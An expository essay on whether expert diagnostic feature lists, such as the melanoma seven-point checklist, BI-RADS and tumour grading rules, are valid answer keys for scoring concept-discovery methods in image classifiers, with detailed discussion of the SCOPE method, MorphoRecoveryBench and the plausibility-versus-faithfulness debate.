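# Expert diagnostic features as ground truth for machine concept discovery

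## Expert diagnostic features, machine concepts, and how the two are compared

People who tell things apart by eye tend to write down the features they rely on. Dermatologists have checklists for melanoma, radiologists have a standard vocabulary for mammograms, pathologists have rules for grading tumours under the microscope, and birdwatchers have field guides. Since the late 2010s, machine-learning researchers have also used these lists to evaluate methods that extract patterns from the internal activity of image-classifying neural networks. They compare the patterns with what specialists have written and score the method by the overlap. Researchers disagree about whether the lists are suitable for this purpose.

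Dermatologists inspect pigmented skin lesions with a dermoscope, a lit magnifier that shows structures beneath the surface. *Seven Point Checklist*, by De Rosa, Russo and colleagues, scores one such lesion. It has pseudopods (finger-like projections) at the lower right, an atypical pigment network, and a blue-white veil in the centre. The pseudopods count for one point and the other two signs for two points each, for a total of five. A score of three or more makes a lesion suspicious, and under the microscope this one was found to be a melanoma 0.8 mm thick.

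*7-Point Checklist*, an online tutorial, defines an atypical network as a black, brown or grey mesh with thick lines and irregular holes, and the veil as a diffuse grey-blue to whitish-blue haze over sheets of heavily pigmented cells. In 1998 the checklist's developers tested the seven criteria on 342 lesions, 117 of them melanomas, and calculated how much each one raises the odds of melanoma (its odds ratio). They gave two points to signs with a ratio above 5 and one point to the remaining four. The veil had by far the highest ratio, at 11.1. With a threshold of three points, the checklist identified 95% of the melanomas and correctly ruled out melanoma in 75% of the harmless moles.

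Each of the seven signs is an expert feature, meaning a named visual sign that specialists use or teach for telling classes apart. Together they make an expert list, the set that a researcher uses as the answer key for a task. Other answer keys are possible. In *Validity and Reliability of Dermoscopic Criteria Used to Differentiate Nevi From Melanoma*, Carrera, Marchetti and colleagues (2016) compared six melanoma checklists, which only partly overlap. The blue-white veil is on four of them, atypical blood vessels are on two, and architectural disorder, a judgement of how chaotic the lesion looks as a whole, is on one. Yet architectural disorder had the strongest link with melanoma in their study. The odds of melanoma were 6.6 times as high where raters saw marked disorder as where they saw none. Nobody had substantially revised the six lists to include signs that dermatologists described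 later, such as shiny white structures.

Two public image collections have criteria of this kind as labels, and *Coherent Concept-based Explanations in Medical Image and Its Application to Skin Lesion* (2023) uses both. PH2 has 200 dermoscopic images. Derm7pt has over 2,000 clinical and dermoscopic images, of which the researchers kept the 827 in the mole and melanoma classes. The labels record whether each criterion is present or absent. The researchers call the criteria, which began as a teaching aid, "dermoscopic concepts" and use the labels as ground truth for a machine.

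### Lists in radiology, pathology and bird guides

For mammograms, the list of features is BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. The American College of Radiology's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) sets it out. For a mass, the radiologist picks one shape, one margin and one density. A circumscribed margin is sharp along at least three quarters of its length, and a spiculated margin has lines radiating from the mass. Calcifications (small deposits of calcium) get one term for their form and another for their distribution. For example, five or more within a centimetre are "grouped". The terms for each property are alternatives, unlike the items of the skin checklist, which add up. The number of features therefore depends on whether "margin" is counted as one feature or four.

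The vocabulary also changes between editions. The American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Manual* (2025) replaces the margin term "microlobulated" with "indistinct". It also restores the shape term "lobulated", which the previous edition had left out, and merges "popcorn-like" calcifications into "coarse", partly because radiology is moving away from food terms. A concept that a researcher named "microlobulated margin" would match the 2013 list exactly but would need reinterpreting to match the 2025 one.

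Pathologists grade invasive breast cancer on three properties of the tissue. For tubule formation, *Grading of invasive breast carcinoma* gives a score of 1 where tubes and glands make up more than 75% of the tumour, 2 where they make up 10 to 75%, and 3 where they make up less than 10%. Pathologists also score nuclear pleomorphism (how far the cell nuclei depart from normal size and shape) and the count of dividing cells from 1 to 3. The sum of the three scores determines the grade. *An international unified approach to reporting and grading invasive breast cancer* describes the same three components and warns that pathologists can reach different answers because these tumours vary.

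Other pathology lists are more descriptive. In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) gathered features of oligodendroglioma, a brain tumour, from the literature, and a pathologist pruned them. The remaining features were uniformly round nuclei with speckled chromatin, clear cytoplasm that gives the cells a fried-egg look, tiny calcifications, and capillaries in a chicken-wire pattern.

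Birdwatchers call their diagnostic features field marks. All About Birds' *Bird ID Skills*, from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, describes them by body region, including the stripe above the eye, the line through it, the ring around it, the whisker mark, the bars across the folded wing, and the patch of colour that identifies many ducks. Most marks are useful only once the search is down to a few similar species, as All About Birds' *Building Skills* warns beginners. For example, the Missouri Department of Conservation's *Learn Key Features* uses wing bars to separate the eastern wood-pewee from the eastern phoebe, which lacks them. A missing mark can be as informative as a present one, which is a problem for methods that report only what is active in a network.

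### How researchers get concepts out of a model

An image network turns a picture into successive layers of numbers. For a given image, the numbers at one layer form a vector *h*, often with a thousand or more entries. In this literature, a concept is a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to some property of images, whether or not anyone has named it. The main methods differ in how much of the expert list the researcher supplies at the start.

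A **concept activation vector** represents a feature that the researcher chooses, such as a blue-white veil. The researcher runs images with and without the veil through a trained network, records *h* for each image, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The concept activation vector *v* is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the side with the veil. For a new image, the dot product *h*·*v* indicates how strongly the layer represents a veil. To see how the concept affects the diagnosis, the researcher computes the gradient of the melanoma score with respect to *h* and takes its dot product with *v*. A positive value means that moving *h* slightly in the direction of *v* raises the score. Researchers usually report the share of melanoma images for which the value is positive. This method can test an expert list item by item, but it cannot find a feature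 that nobody thought to label.

In a **concept bottleneck model**, the list is part of the architecture. One part of the model predicts the named features from the image, and a second part predicts the class from those features alone. A dermatologist can correct a wrongly predicted veil and see how the diagnosis changes. However, the classifier has no proper access to useful information that the list leaves out. Lazard and colleagues reduce this problem by using a very long list. They mined 989 terms from the captions of pathology teaching videos, and they rewrite the network's summary of a tissue slide as a weighted sum of a few of those terms plus a remainder. The bottleneck version of their model discards the remainder, so the classifier is still limited to terms that pathologists use.

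Concept discovery means finding patterns without specifying them in advance. One way to do this is **clustering**, in which the researcher cuts images into patches, records the network's activity for each patch, and groups patches with similar activity. Each group is a candidate concept, which the algorithm does not name. One group might contain patches with a bluish haze, and another might contain patches with hairs across them.

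A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that represents the activity of the first using a few items from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns *h* into a code *z* with thousands of entries, nearly all zero, and its decoder rebuilds *h* as a sum of dictionary directions weighted by *z*. Training minimises the squared difference between *h* and its reconstruction. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans. One of their two chosen configurations had a dictionary of 8,192 items, with about 160 active for an average image. Researchers hope that each item corresponds to one property of the images, such as the presence of a particular organ.

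Training does not guarantee meaningful features, so a discovery method can do very well by its own measure and still return features that mean almost nothing. Wesp and colleagues ran the same procedure on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. The autoencoders still accounted for up to 91.5% of the variance in its activity, compared with up to 94.1% for a trained medical network. But when the researchers tried to identify anatomy from the random network's codes, they scored at most 0.651 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and the trained networks' full activity gives about 0.91.

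The items also come without names. Wesp and colleagues had a vision-language model write a description for each of 100 items, then had a separate run of the same model pick the right description out of five. For the better of the two trained networks, it chose correctly 83 times, well above chance. But the same model wrote the descriptions and did the matching, and Wesp and colleagues name evaluation by experts as a key next step. Lazard and colleagues point out that in pathology, someone still has to inspect and label the clusters and autoencoder directions.

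In *DeepMiner*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained a network to sort patches of mammograms into normal, benign and malignant, with no other labels, and selected 60 of the 2,048 units in its last convolutional layer. A radiologist and a medical physicist looked at the patches that activated each unit most. At least one of them could name a medical phenomenon for 45 of the 60 units, and the researchers compared these names with the BI-RADS lexicon. An expert list like this is appealing as an outside standard because specialists wrote it before the model existed and for their own reasons, so a method cannot score well against it merely by satisfying its own training objective. The 15 unnamed units are harder to interpret because they may be noise or may respond to something for which radiology has no word.

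### Matching, and a worked example

To compare machine concepts with a list of expert features, a researcher needs a rule for when the two match. Synonyms, such as "irregular blotches" in De Rosa and colleagues and "irregular pigmentation" in the online tutorial, are easy to match, but distinct features that look alike are harder. The tutorial warns that the blue-whitish areas of a regressing lesion are virtually indistinguishable from the blue-white veil, yet regression scores one point and the veil two, so a concept that responds to bluish haze could match either or both. Lazard and colleagues use a large language model to judge matches and instruct it to be generous. It may accept "necrosis" for a particular type of necrosis, and even a high ratio of nucleus to cytoplasm for a high tumour grade. A generous rule raises the scores of bad concepts as well as good ones, so they also run randomly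 chosen concepts through the same pipeline to measure the score expected by chance.

In an invented example, an expert list for melanoma has 10 features and a discovery method returns 12 concepts. Using a set rule, a dermatologist compares the two and pairs 6 of the concepts with 6 of the features.

- **Precision** is the share of returned concepts that match the list: 6/12 = 0.50.
- **Recall** is the share of listed features that the method recovered: 6/10 = 0.60.
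- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.60/1.10, or about 0.55.

The example assumes that every match is one to one. When two concepts match the same feature, the number of correct concepts differs from the number of recovered features, and the researcher has to count them separately, as Lazard and colleagues do.

Six pairs are *matched*. Four listed features are *missed*, either because the method failed to extract them or because the model does not represent them. Six concepts are *unlisted*, and all six count equally against precision, even though one might respond to the shiny white structures that the older checklists leave out, another to ink that a surgeon drew around the lesion, and another to nothing that anyone can describe. Lazard and colleagues mark any claim that fits no reference feature as incorrect, and in their worked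 illustrations as "hallucinated", although they say their method is meant to suggest morphology that pathologists have not yet described. The label may usually be fair for a tumour type that pathologists know thoroughly, but it is much less obviously fair where the list is short, old or one of several. For example, a concept for architectural disorder would be unlisted under the seven-point checklist but matched under CASH, the only one of the six checklists that includes it.

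The central question is whether an unlisted concept is an error. We cannot use the score to answer this, because the score is already based on an assumed answer.

### Decodable, used and valid

People confuse three claims about a feature. The blue-white veil is *decodable* if a researcher can detect it from the model's internal activity, whether or not the model uses it. It is *used* if changing only the veil in the image changes the model's output. It is a *valid* cue if its link to melanoma holds in new data gathered under different conditions, regardless of what any model does.

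Evidence for one of these often tells us little about the others. The anatomy scores of Wesp and colleagues measure what is decodable, and even their random network scored somewhat above chance, so the images alone account for a little of the decodability. Wu and colleagues came closer to measuring use, because they chose units by influence, which they calculated as a unit's highest activation on an image multiplied by its weight towards the predicted class. That ties the unit to the output, but its name is still a human interpretation. A unit that a radiologist labels "spiculation" might respond to something that usually accompanies it. The odds ratios of Carrera and colleagues, from lesions that twelve clinics in seven countries contributed, bear on validity but don't involve a model.

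In practice, a feature can have some of these properties without the others. A model may encode the veil without using it. It may also rely on surgical ink, which is decodable and used but stops predicting melanoma in a clinic where nobody draws on the skin. A cue that predicts the label only because of how the training data were gathered is called a *shortcut*. A match with an expert list shows, at best, that the model's activity encodes something specialists regard as valid. Showing that the model uses it takes separate evidence, such as each concept's contribution to the classifier's score, which Lazard and colleagues calculate.

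Researchers who treat the expert list as ground truth argue that if a method cannot recover well-established signs, the new ones it reports should not be believed. Critics respond that agreement with experts measures plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people), not faithfulness (how accurately it reflects what drives the model's output). Those who hope to learn from the models argue that some departures from the list are discoveries, and that a score that counts them as mistakes will hide them.

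## The case for scoring explanations against expert features

Suppose two models correctly predict that a patient is at high risk of sepsis. Model A's explanation cites the patient's age, 37, and visible distress. Model B's explanation cites a temperature of 102°F, a raised heart rate and other standard warning signs. A clinician can check B's explanation against what doctors know about sepsis, but A's suggests that the model relies on irrelevant details and may fail on the next patient. Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) use this example in *T-FIX* to argue that researchers should score explanations against criteria set by experts. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024) had already proposed scoring groups of pixels, words and measurements this way in *The FIX Benchmark*, and found that popular explanation methods agreed poorly with expert knowledge.

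Havaldar and colleagues tested six large language models on seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine, and scored each explanation by roughly the share of its claims that fit experts' criteria. Average scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.91 for maps of cosmic matter, but only from 0.30 to 0.56 for sepsis. They found no consistent link between a model's score and its accuracy, so measuring accuracy is no substitute for checking the explanation. *ReCAP* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about models that diagnose from named concepts. A critic could argue that this result counts against the criteria, since a model can evidently be accurate without reasoning as the experts say it should.

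### Four premises

The first argument for using an expert feature list as the answer key is that it is independent of the model, since specialists wrote it before the model existed. Radiology reports have this advantage too, and *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) uses them as the key, counting how many of the reported findings are among a model's top-ranked concepts. Other recent keys are less independent because a language model drafted them and experts then reviewed the draft. Havaldar and colleagues had a language model draft their criteria from the literature, and the experts left about 90% of the draft unchanged. In *RadDiff* (2026), GPT-4o proposed 150 candidate differences between sets of chest X-rays, and radiologists cut these to 57.

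The listed features should also predict the condition. For melanoma, the odds ratios behind the seven-point checklist are evidence that they do. Without such evidence, agreement with a list would show only that a method reproduces what specialists believe.

Another premise is that a method that fails to recover known features should not be trusted to find unknown ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show that a severe failure can go unnoticed. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial network activity built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types accounted for a respectable 71% or so of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. Nobody can plant features in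 a real pathology model, and an expert list is the nearest available substitute for known features.

The last premise is that, without an outside standard, people can find a plausible story for almost any heatmap or cluster. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the resulting features received automatic interpretability ratings about as high as those from trained models. Similarly, when Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of the autoencoder at random values, it scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for full training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study in which a dead fish seemed to respond to pictures, calls for comparing every explanation with what a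 meaningless model would produce.

### How MorphoRecoveryBench and SCOPE work

Lazard and colleagues built a test based on this argument, called MorphoRecoveryBench. In each of its seven tasks, a classifier separates two groups of tumours using stained tissue slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive. Five tasks concern breast, lung, kidney, liver and brain tumour subtypes that pathologists recognise under the microscope. The other two concern molecular groups: basal-like breast cancer, which laboratories identify by gene activity, and colorectal cancer with high microsatellite instability (MSI-high), a build-up of unrepaired DNA copying errors.

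In four of the tasks, both classes have distinctive features. In the other three, only one class does, and the other contains everything else. This leaves eleven classes to explain. For each, the researchers collected features from the literature, preferring the World Health Organization's tumour classification where it was clear enough. A pathologist then removed generic or ambiguous features and approved a one- to three-sentence description, which serves as the ground truth.

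SCOPE is their method for producing explanations to compare with the key. It uses PathGen-CLIP-L, a vision-language model that turns both images and phrases into vectors of 768 numbers. An image's vector should lie close to the vectors of phrases that describe it. An average slide yields about 12,000 small tiles. A trained classifier takes a weighted average of the tile vectors, **z**, giving more weight to tiles that help separate the classes. It then uses a set of weights, **w**, to compute the class score from **z**.

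SCOPE then rewrites **z** as a combination of the 989 terms in the concept bank. When the researchers built the bank, they removed diagnoses such as "carcinoma" and kept visible features such as "signet ring cell", so that an explanation could not simply name the answer. After centring the image and text vectors to make them comparable, SCOPE looks for non-negative weights *u* that minimise

‖**Cu** − **z**‖² + 2λ Σ *u*ₖ

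where each column of **C** is the vector **c**ₖ of one term. The first part is the error in reconstructing **z**. The second is a charge on the total weight, and it drives most weights to zero, leaving about 25 terms per slide. The contribution of term *k* to the class score is *u*ₖ(**c**ₖ·**w**). Together with a remainder and a constant, these contributions add up exactly to the classifier's log-odds for the class.

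Averaging the contributions over all slides gives a ranked list of terms for each class. The language model GPT-5.2 summarises the list in one to three sentences. In a separate step, the same model splits the summary into claims, marks each claim correct or incorrect, and marks each feature in the reference as matched or missing. These marks determine precision, recall and F1.

To check the judge, a pathologist graded 47 explanations in the same way. The two sets of F1 scores correlated at *r* = 0.87. This is good evidence that the judge's scores separate better methods from worse ones, although the 47 explanations came from methods of very different quality, which tends to raise a correlation. The judge's absolute scores are less certain, because its average F1 for the 11 SCOPE explanations in the sample was 0.52 and the pathologist's was 0.44.

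### Why sparse attribution recovers more than dense attribution

Concepts drawn at random from the bank, then summarised and judged in the same way, had an average F1 of 0.09. Three of the methods that Lazard and colleagues compared with SCOPE describe each tile separately. Dense attribution, which scores every term in the bank by its cosine similarity to the tile, reached 0.11, which was not statistically significantly different from random. Keeping only the 25 highest-scoring terms per tile raised F1 to 0.31, and sparse decomposition of each tile raised it to 0.47. SCOPE reached 0.50, which is not significantly better than 0.47, but it decomposes each slide once instead of thousands of times, which takes 5.5 milliseconds instead of about 66 seconds.

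The dense and sparse tile methods classified tumours almost equally well, with average AUROCs (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.88 and 0.90. A researcher who compared only these scores would have had little reason to prefer either method, and would not have known that the dense method's explanations were no better than chance. This is the study's best evidence for scoring explanations against expert features.

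Lazard and colleagues traced the failure to how cosine similarity behaves with a large vocabulary. They took 200 concepts relevant to the kidney and collected 200 image patches with each concept and 200 without it. The cosine score for "clear cytoplasm" separated patches with that feature from patches without it well, but so did the scores for "clear nucleus" and "corps ronds", which are different concepts. On average, 83 terms in the bank distinguished patches with a given concept from patches without it at an AUROC of at least 0.65. A classifier trained on such scores can use dozens of wrong terms in place of the right one. In a simulation with one true concept of typical quality and 15 or more spurious ones, the true concept usually did not rank first.

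Sparse decomposition cut the average number of terms from 83 to 1.9. Cosine similarity scores each term on its own, so many related terms can score highly for the same image. Sparse decomposition weights the terms jointly. Once one term has accounted for part of the image vector, a second term that points in a similar direction hardly reduces the error but still adds to the penalty on weight, so its weight tends to stay at zero. However, the average AUROC for detecting the right concept fell from 0.73 to 0.58, which means that the sparse method is less sensitive and often misses a concept that is present.

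### What limits the score

SCOPE averages 0.50, but its scores differ widely between classes. The table gives a shortened version of each reference, with the F1 scores for random concepts and for SCOPE.

| Class | Features in the reference, shortened | Random | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, lobular | small separate cells, often in single file | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Breast, basal-like | solid growth, no tubules, necrosis, many dividing cells | 0.23 | 0.52 |
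| Lung, squamous | keratin, squamous pearls, bridges between cells | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Lung, adenocarcinoma | glands in one of several patterns | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Kidney, clear-cell | clear cytoplasm, network of small vessels | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Kidney, papillary or chromophobe | no vessel network, papillary growth, pink cytoplasm | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Liver, hepatocellular | many vessels, trabecular or solid growth | 0.03 | 0.50 |
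| Liver, cholangiocarcinoma | duct-like patterns, abundant fibrous tissue | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Brain, oligodendroglioma | round nuclei, fried-egg cells, chicken-wire capillaries | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Brain, astrocytoma | fibrillary cells, irregular dark nuclei | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| Colorectum, MSI-high | lymphocytes in the tumour, mucin, solid growth | 0.11 | 0.43 |

Some references are easier to match by chance. The reference for basal-like breast cancer is long and full of features that many aggressive tumours share, so even random terms score 0.23.

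The class with the lowest score, papillary and chromophobe kidney tumours, shows a different problem. One feature of these tumours is the absence of the vessel network found in clear-cell tumours. SCOPE's weights cannot be negative, so it can report the network as a feature of clear-cell tumours but cannot report its absence in the others. It recovered 40% of the reference features for this class in every run.

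The choice of vision-language model mattered more than any of this. The average F1 was 0.50 with PathGen-CLIP-L, but only 0.27 with MUSK and 0.22 with CONCH, two other pathology models, even though all three supported accurate classifiers. Lazard and colleagues suspect that PathGen-CLIP-L did better because its training captions describe tissue in more detail. In *PathGen-1.6M*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had language models write those captions for 1.6 million patches from about 7,300 TCGA slides, and used the slides' pathology reports to help choose the patches.

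The benchmark's slides also come from TCGA, so the winning model, PathGen-CLIP-L, had probably seen some of them with descriptions attached. This weakens the premise that the list and the model are independent. Results from a second archive, CPTAC, are somewhat reassuring. When the researchers applied their TCGA-trained lung classifier there, the F1 for adenocarcinoma stayed at 0.52, and for squamous carcinoma it rose from 0.49 to 0.58. But this test changes only the slides, and PathGen-CLIP-L would still have learned from text that reflects the same pathologists' knowledge as the list.

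Missing vocabulary also lowers the score. When the researchers added the reference terms that the bank lacked, average recall rose from 0.60 to 0.68 and F1 from 0.50 to 0.55. The biggest gain was for hepatocellular carcinoma, which had seven missing terms and whose recall rose from 0.48 to 0.81. Simply enlarging the bank to 3,346 terms did not change F1. So the method may miss a feature just because the bank has no term for it.

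The references limit the scores in two further ways. They are coarser than the explanations, because a consensus description covers only typical, widely accepted features. The graded explanation for squamous lung cancer correctly mentioned keratin and bridges between cells, but its precision was 0.30 because it also mentioned necrosis, dividing cells and several other details that were not in the reference. Some of those details may well have been on the slides. Recall is also limited, because a reference sums up many studies and a single cohort may not contain every feature in it. Lazard and colleagues say that the highest achievable recall is unknown. A score of 0.50 therefore does not mean that an explanation is half right, but the gap between 0.50 and 0.09 is still informative because random concepts are scored against the same references.

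### Labels defined by features and labels defined by outcomes

Pathologists define squamous carcinoma of the lung partly by keratin and bridges between cells. If a tumour has none of the defining features, the diagnosis is wrong. Laboratories, however, establish microsatellite instability by testing DNA or proteins, and its reference list contains features that pathologists have so far found to accompany it. If a tumour has the instability but none of those features, the diagnosis is still correct and the list is incomplete.

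Expert features are strongest as ground truth for labels like "squamous", which pathologists define by a list of features. The people who labelled the training slides looked for those features, so a classifier that reproduces their labels must depend on the features or on something correlated with them. If an explanation omits the listed features, either the explanation method has failed or the classifier is using a correlate, and both are useful to know. An unlisted concept is unlikely to be a major discovery about what makes a tumour squamous, because the definition already settles that.

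When a model predicts an outcome such as survival or a mutation, the list of expert features may be incomplete. The model may pick up a sign that pathologists have not described, as one did when it linked tumour cells next to fat to survival in colorectal cancer. Recall is still informative, because well-established signs should turn up if the cohort contains them, but low precision is much less informative.

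Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, measured how much a model depends on defining features. Gleason grading sorts prostate cancer into patterns 3, 4 and 5 by the shape and arrangement of its glands. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 items and used pathologists' outlines of gland types to name 69 of them. Then they set the named items for one pattern at a time to zero before passing the code to the grading network. The network's pattern 3 calls fell by 98%, its pattern 5 calls by 90% and its pattern 4 calls by 49%. On a subset of 100 slides, removing the same number of equally active unnamed items produced changes ranging from a 15% fall to a 31% rise in calls.

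The researchers supplied the names from the start, so this was not rediscovery. But it does show that a model trained on labels defined by features can rely heavily on those features. Half of the pattern 4 calls survived, which Zafeiriou and colleagues attribute partly to a gland type that belongs to pattern 4 but had no named items of its own. So even when features define a label, the answer key can omit part of the definition.

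Many well-known expert lists belong to the weaker kind, in which the features suggest a diagnosis but don't define it. A dermatologist sees a blue-white veil through a dermoscope, but a pathologist decides whether the lesion is a melanoma by looking at the tissue under a microscope. Likewise, a spiculated margin on a mammogram raises suspicion of cancer, and a biopsy confirms it or rules it out. The grade of a breast tumour, by contrast, is defined by the sum of its scores for tubules, nuclei and dividing cells.

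A feature that once defined a diagnosis can also become one that only correlates with it. The World Health Organization's classification now requires two genetic changes for a diagnosis of oligodendroglioma, so the fried-egg cells that pathologists once used to define the tumour now only correlate with the diagnosis.

On TCGA, the two molecular classes in MorphoRecoveryBench did not score much worse than the subtypes. On CPTAC, however, F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.31 for basal-like breast cancer and from 0.43 to 0.27 for MSI-high colorectal cancer, while the lung scores did not fall much. This fits the distinction, but CPTAC has only 261 breast slides and 73 colorectal slides, compared with 1,343 lung slides, so cohort size could also explain the difference.

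A measurement can sometimes replace the written list for molecular questions. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) scores a model's units by how well they follow cell identities measured from gene expression in the same tissue.

### Hypotheses without an answer key

Rediscovering known features matters mostly as a step towards discovering new ones. After the benchmark, Lazard and colleagues applied SCOPE to 35 further tasks, most of them about mutations or other molecular properties of tumours. They dropped nine because the classifier's AUROC was 0.6 or lower, meaning it had learned too little to explain. The remaining 26 tasks produced 34 hypotheses about what distinguishes a class. A few, such as the one for lobular breast cancer, overlap with the benchmark, but most have no agreed reference.

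The researchers present all 34 as unvalidated. They discuss in detail only the one for head and neck cancers caused by human papillomavirus (HPV). SCOPE's description of HPV-positive tumours includes nests of small dark "basaloid" cells and a dense infiltrate of lymphocytes. Two earlier studies using other methods had reported broadly similar patterns, but the description also includes finer details that neither study had established.

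Other entries contain mistakes that a reader with some medical knowledge can catch without an answer key. The hypothesis for HPV-*negative* tumours includes koilocytic change, a cell alteration that HPV produces. Three of the four kidney hypotheses mention sebaceous features, although sebaceous glands belong to the skin. The pathologist who reviewed the benchmark explanations found that their most common error was of this kind, naming a concept absent from the organ concerned. Because there is no answer key, catching a less obvious mistake, such as a wrong claim about the collagen in tumours with a *PIK3CA* mutation, would require new data.

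Success on the benchmark should raise confidence in the 34 hypotheses only to the extent that the two settings are similar. On the benchmark, where the labels are relatively easy to read from tissue, 45% of SCOPE's claims matched the reference. Some of the rest were too specific rather than wrong, but there is no reason to expect a better rate on harder tasks. Known features are also likely to be the common and conspicuous ones. The autoencoders in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features, so a method could do well on known signs and still miss rare ones that nobody has described. And SCOPE can express a new finding only as a combination of terms pathologists already use.

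Failure on a benchmark like this is therefore more informative than success. Dense attribution's failure is a good reason to ignore its results for an unexplained mutation, whereas SCOPE's score only justifies testing its hypotheses properly. Lazard and colleagues suggest having experts grade the proposed features on a new set of patients, then checking whether the grades are associated with the molecular label.

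## The objection that agreement shows plausibility, not what the model does

A researcher could train a text generator on dermatologists' case notes and use it to add a sentence about veils and irregular networks to each of a melanoma classifier's diagnoses. These sentences would agree almost perfectly with the seven-point checklist, even if the classifier were responding to surgical ink. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses a generator of this kind to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. The generator's sentences are plausible because it learned from human explanations, but nothing makes them faithful to how the classifier reached its prediction.

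An explanation can also show correctly what a model does and still agree poorly with expert features. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing medical AI, describes a flawed classifier that uses patient information in the image background to tell sick patients from healthy ones. A heatmap that highlights this information correctly shows what the classifier relies on, but scores badly against an outline of the tumour. A researcher who chose heatmaps by their agreement with the outline would therefore discard the one that revealed the flaw.

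Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should use neither human ratings of an explanation nor human-provided gold labels. People who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. An explanation also has to work for the model's mistakes as well as its successes, whereas gold labels reflect what the model should have done. An expert list is a gold label. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that plausibility has its uses, but they consider it dangerous to mistake it for faithfulness, for example when a judge relies on a convincing but false account of why a model predicts that someone will reoffend. Later that year, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they went further and called the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

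Weina Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, apply the argument to medical images. They compare an explanation method to a telescope because it should show what is there, in this case the model's decision process, which may differ from a doctor's. They define computed plausibility as the similarity between the features people consider important and the features the explanation picks out, and a score against an expert list fits that definition. In a review they cite, plausibility was the most common criterion, measured in 68 of the 181 papers that evaluated new explanation methods quantitatively.

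They also have some evidence that plausibility can do harm. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons each graded 25 brain tumours from MRI scans with an AI suggestion and a heatmap, and rated from 0 to 10 how well the heatmap matched their own judgement. The average rating was 6.45 when the surgeon's final grade agreed with the AI and 3.82 when it did not. This is weak evidence of persuasion, since a surgeon who had already reached the same grade might also like the heatmap better. In a separate comparison of 16 heatmap methods, those with higher average plausibility also gave more convincing explanations for wrong predictions. This is expected if plausibility does not track correctness, because making explanations more plausible overall also makes them more plausible when the prediction is wrong. Using a simple model in which the doctor either accepts the AI's answer or keeps her own, Weina Jin and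 colleagues prove that when plausibility does not track correctness, the pair can never be more accurate than the better of the two alone.

### Why a low score is ambiguous

If a discovery method returns no concept that matches the blue-white veil, the classifier may not use the veil, but three other causes can produce the same result.

A discovery method may miss an expert feature that the model uses. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Paccotacya-Yanque, Bissoto and Avila (2024) applied two discovery methods, ACE and ICE, to a melanoma classifier and compared the results with annotated skin structures. Some of ICE's concepts matched no annotated structure, and others matched different structures in different images. The researchers suggest that the network may not base its decisions on these structures, but they also note that ACE's concepts depend on how it divides the image, that ICE's depend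 on a threshold, and that ICE often marked most of the lesion. The mismatch could therefore mean either that the network ignores the structures or that the methods are too coarse to show them. Lazard and colleagues' results raise the same doubt, because their scores roughly halved when they changed the vision-language model, although the classifiers stayed accurate.

The classifier behind their dense attribution was trained on the misleading concept scores, so the near-chance explanation may have correctly described how the classifier computed its output. The expert list exposed a defect, but not necessarily a lack of faithfulness.

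Wrong labels can also lower the score. CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, is the standard test for concept bottleneck models. Researchers usually give every photograph of a species the same feature labels, derived by majority vote. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that these labels match what annotators marked on individual photographs for only about 82% of image–feature pairs. For example, a photograph may be labelled with a leg colour even though the bird's legs are hidden. A concept that correctly responded only to visible legs would be marked wrong on that photograph.

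Finally, the feature may hardly occur in the data. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) used a network to label 33,126 skin images for the seven checklist features. Only 41 images had a veil score of 0.5 or more. These scores are estimates, and the true number may be higher, but a classifier trained on such images has little opportunity to learn the veil.

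Rahman and colleagues tested their audit, which alters one feature at a time in generated images, on a classifier they had trained to separate images with high veil scores from images with low ones. They expected the audit to identify the veil, but it identified blood vessels and pigmentation, so it failed by the rule they had set in advance. They then found that the two groups of images differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the veil score, but by 1.22 in the score for blood vessels. The classifier was mostly detecting something other than the veil, and the audit had been at least partly right.

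### Why a high score is ambiguous too

Concept activation vectors passed the test on the same classifier and identified the veil. Rahman and colleagues regard this result as circular because they had used the same labels to choose both the classifier's training images and the concept vector's example images. The classifier and the vector therefore reflected the same confusion between veils and blood vessels.

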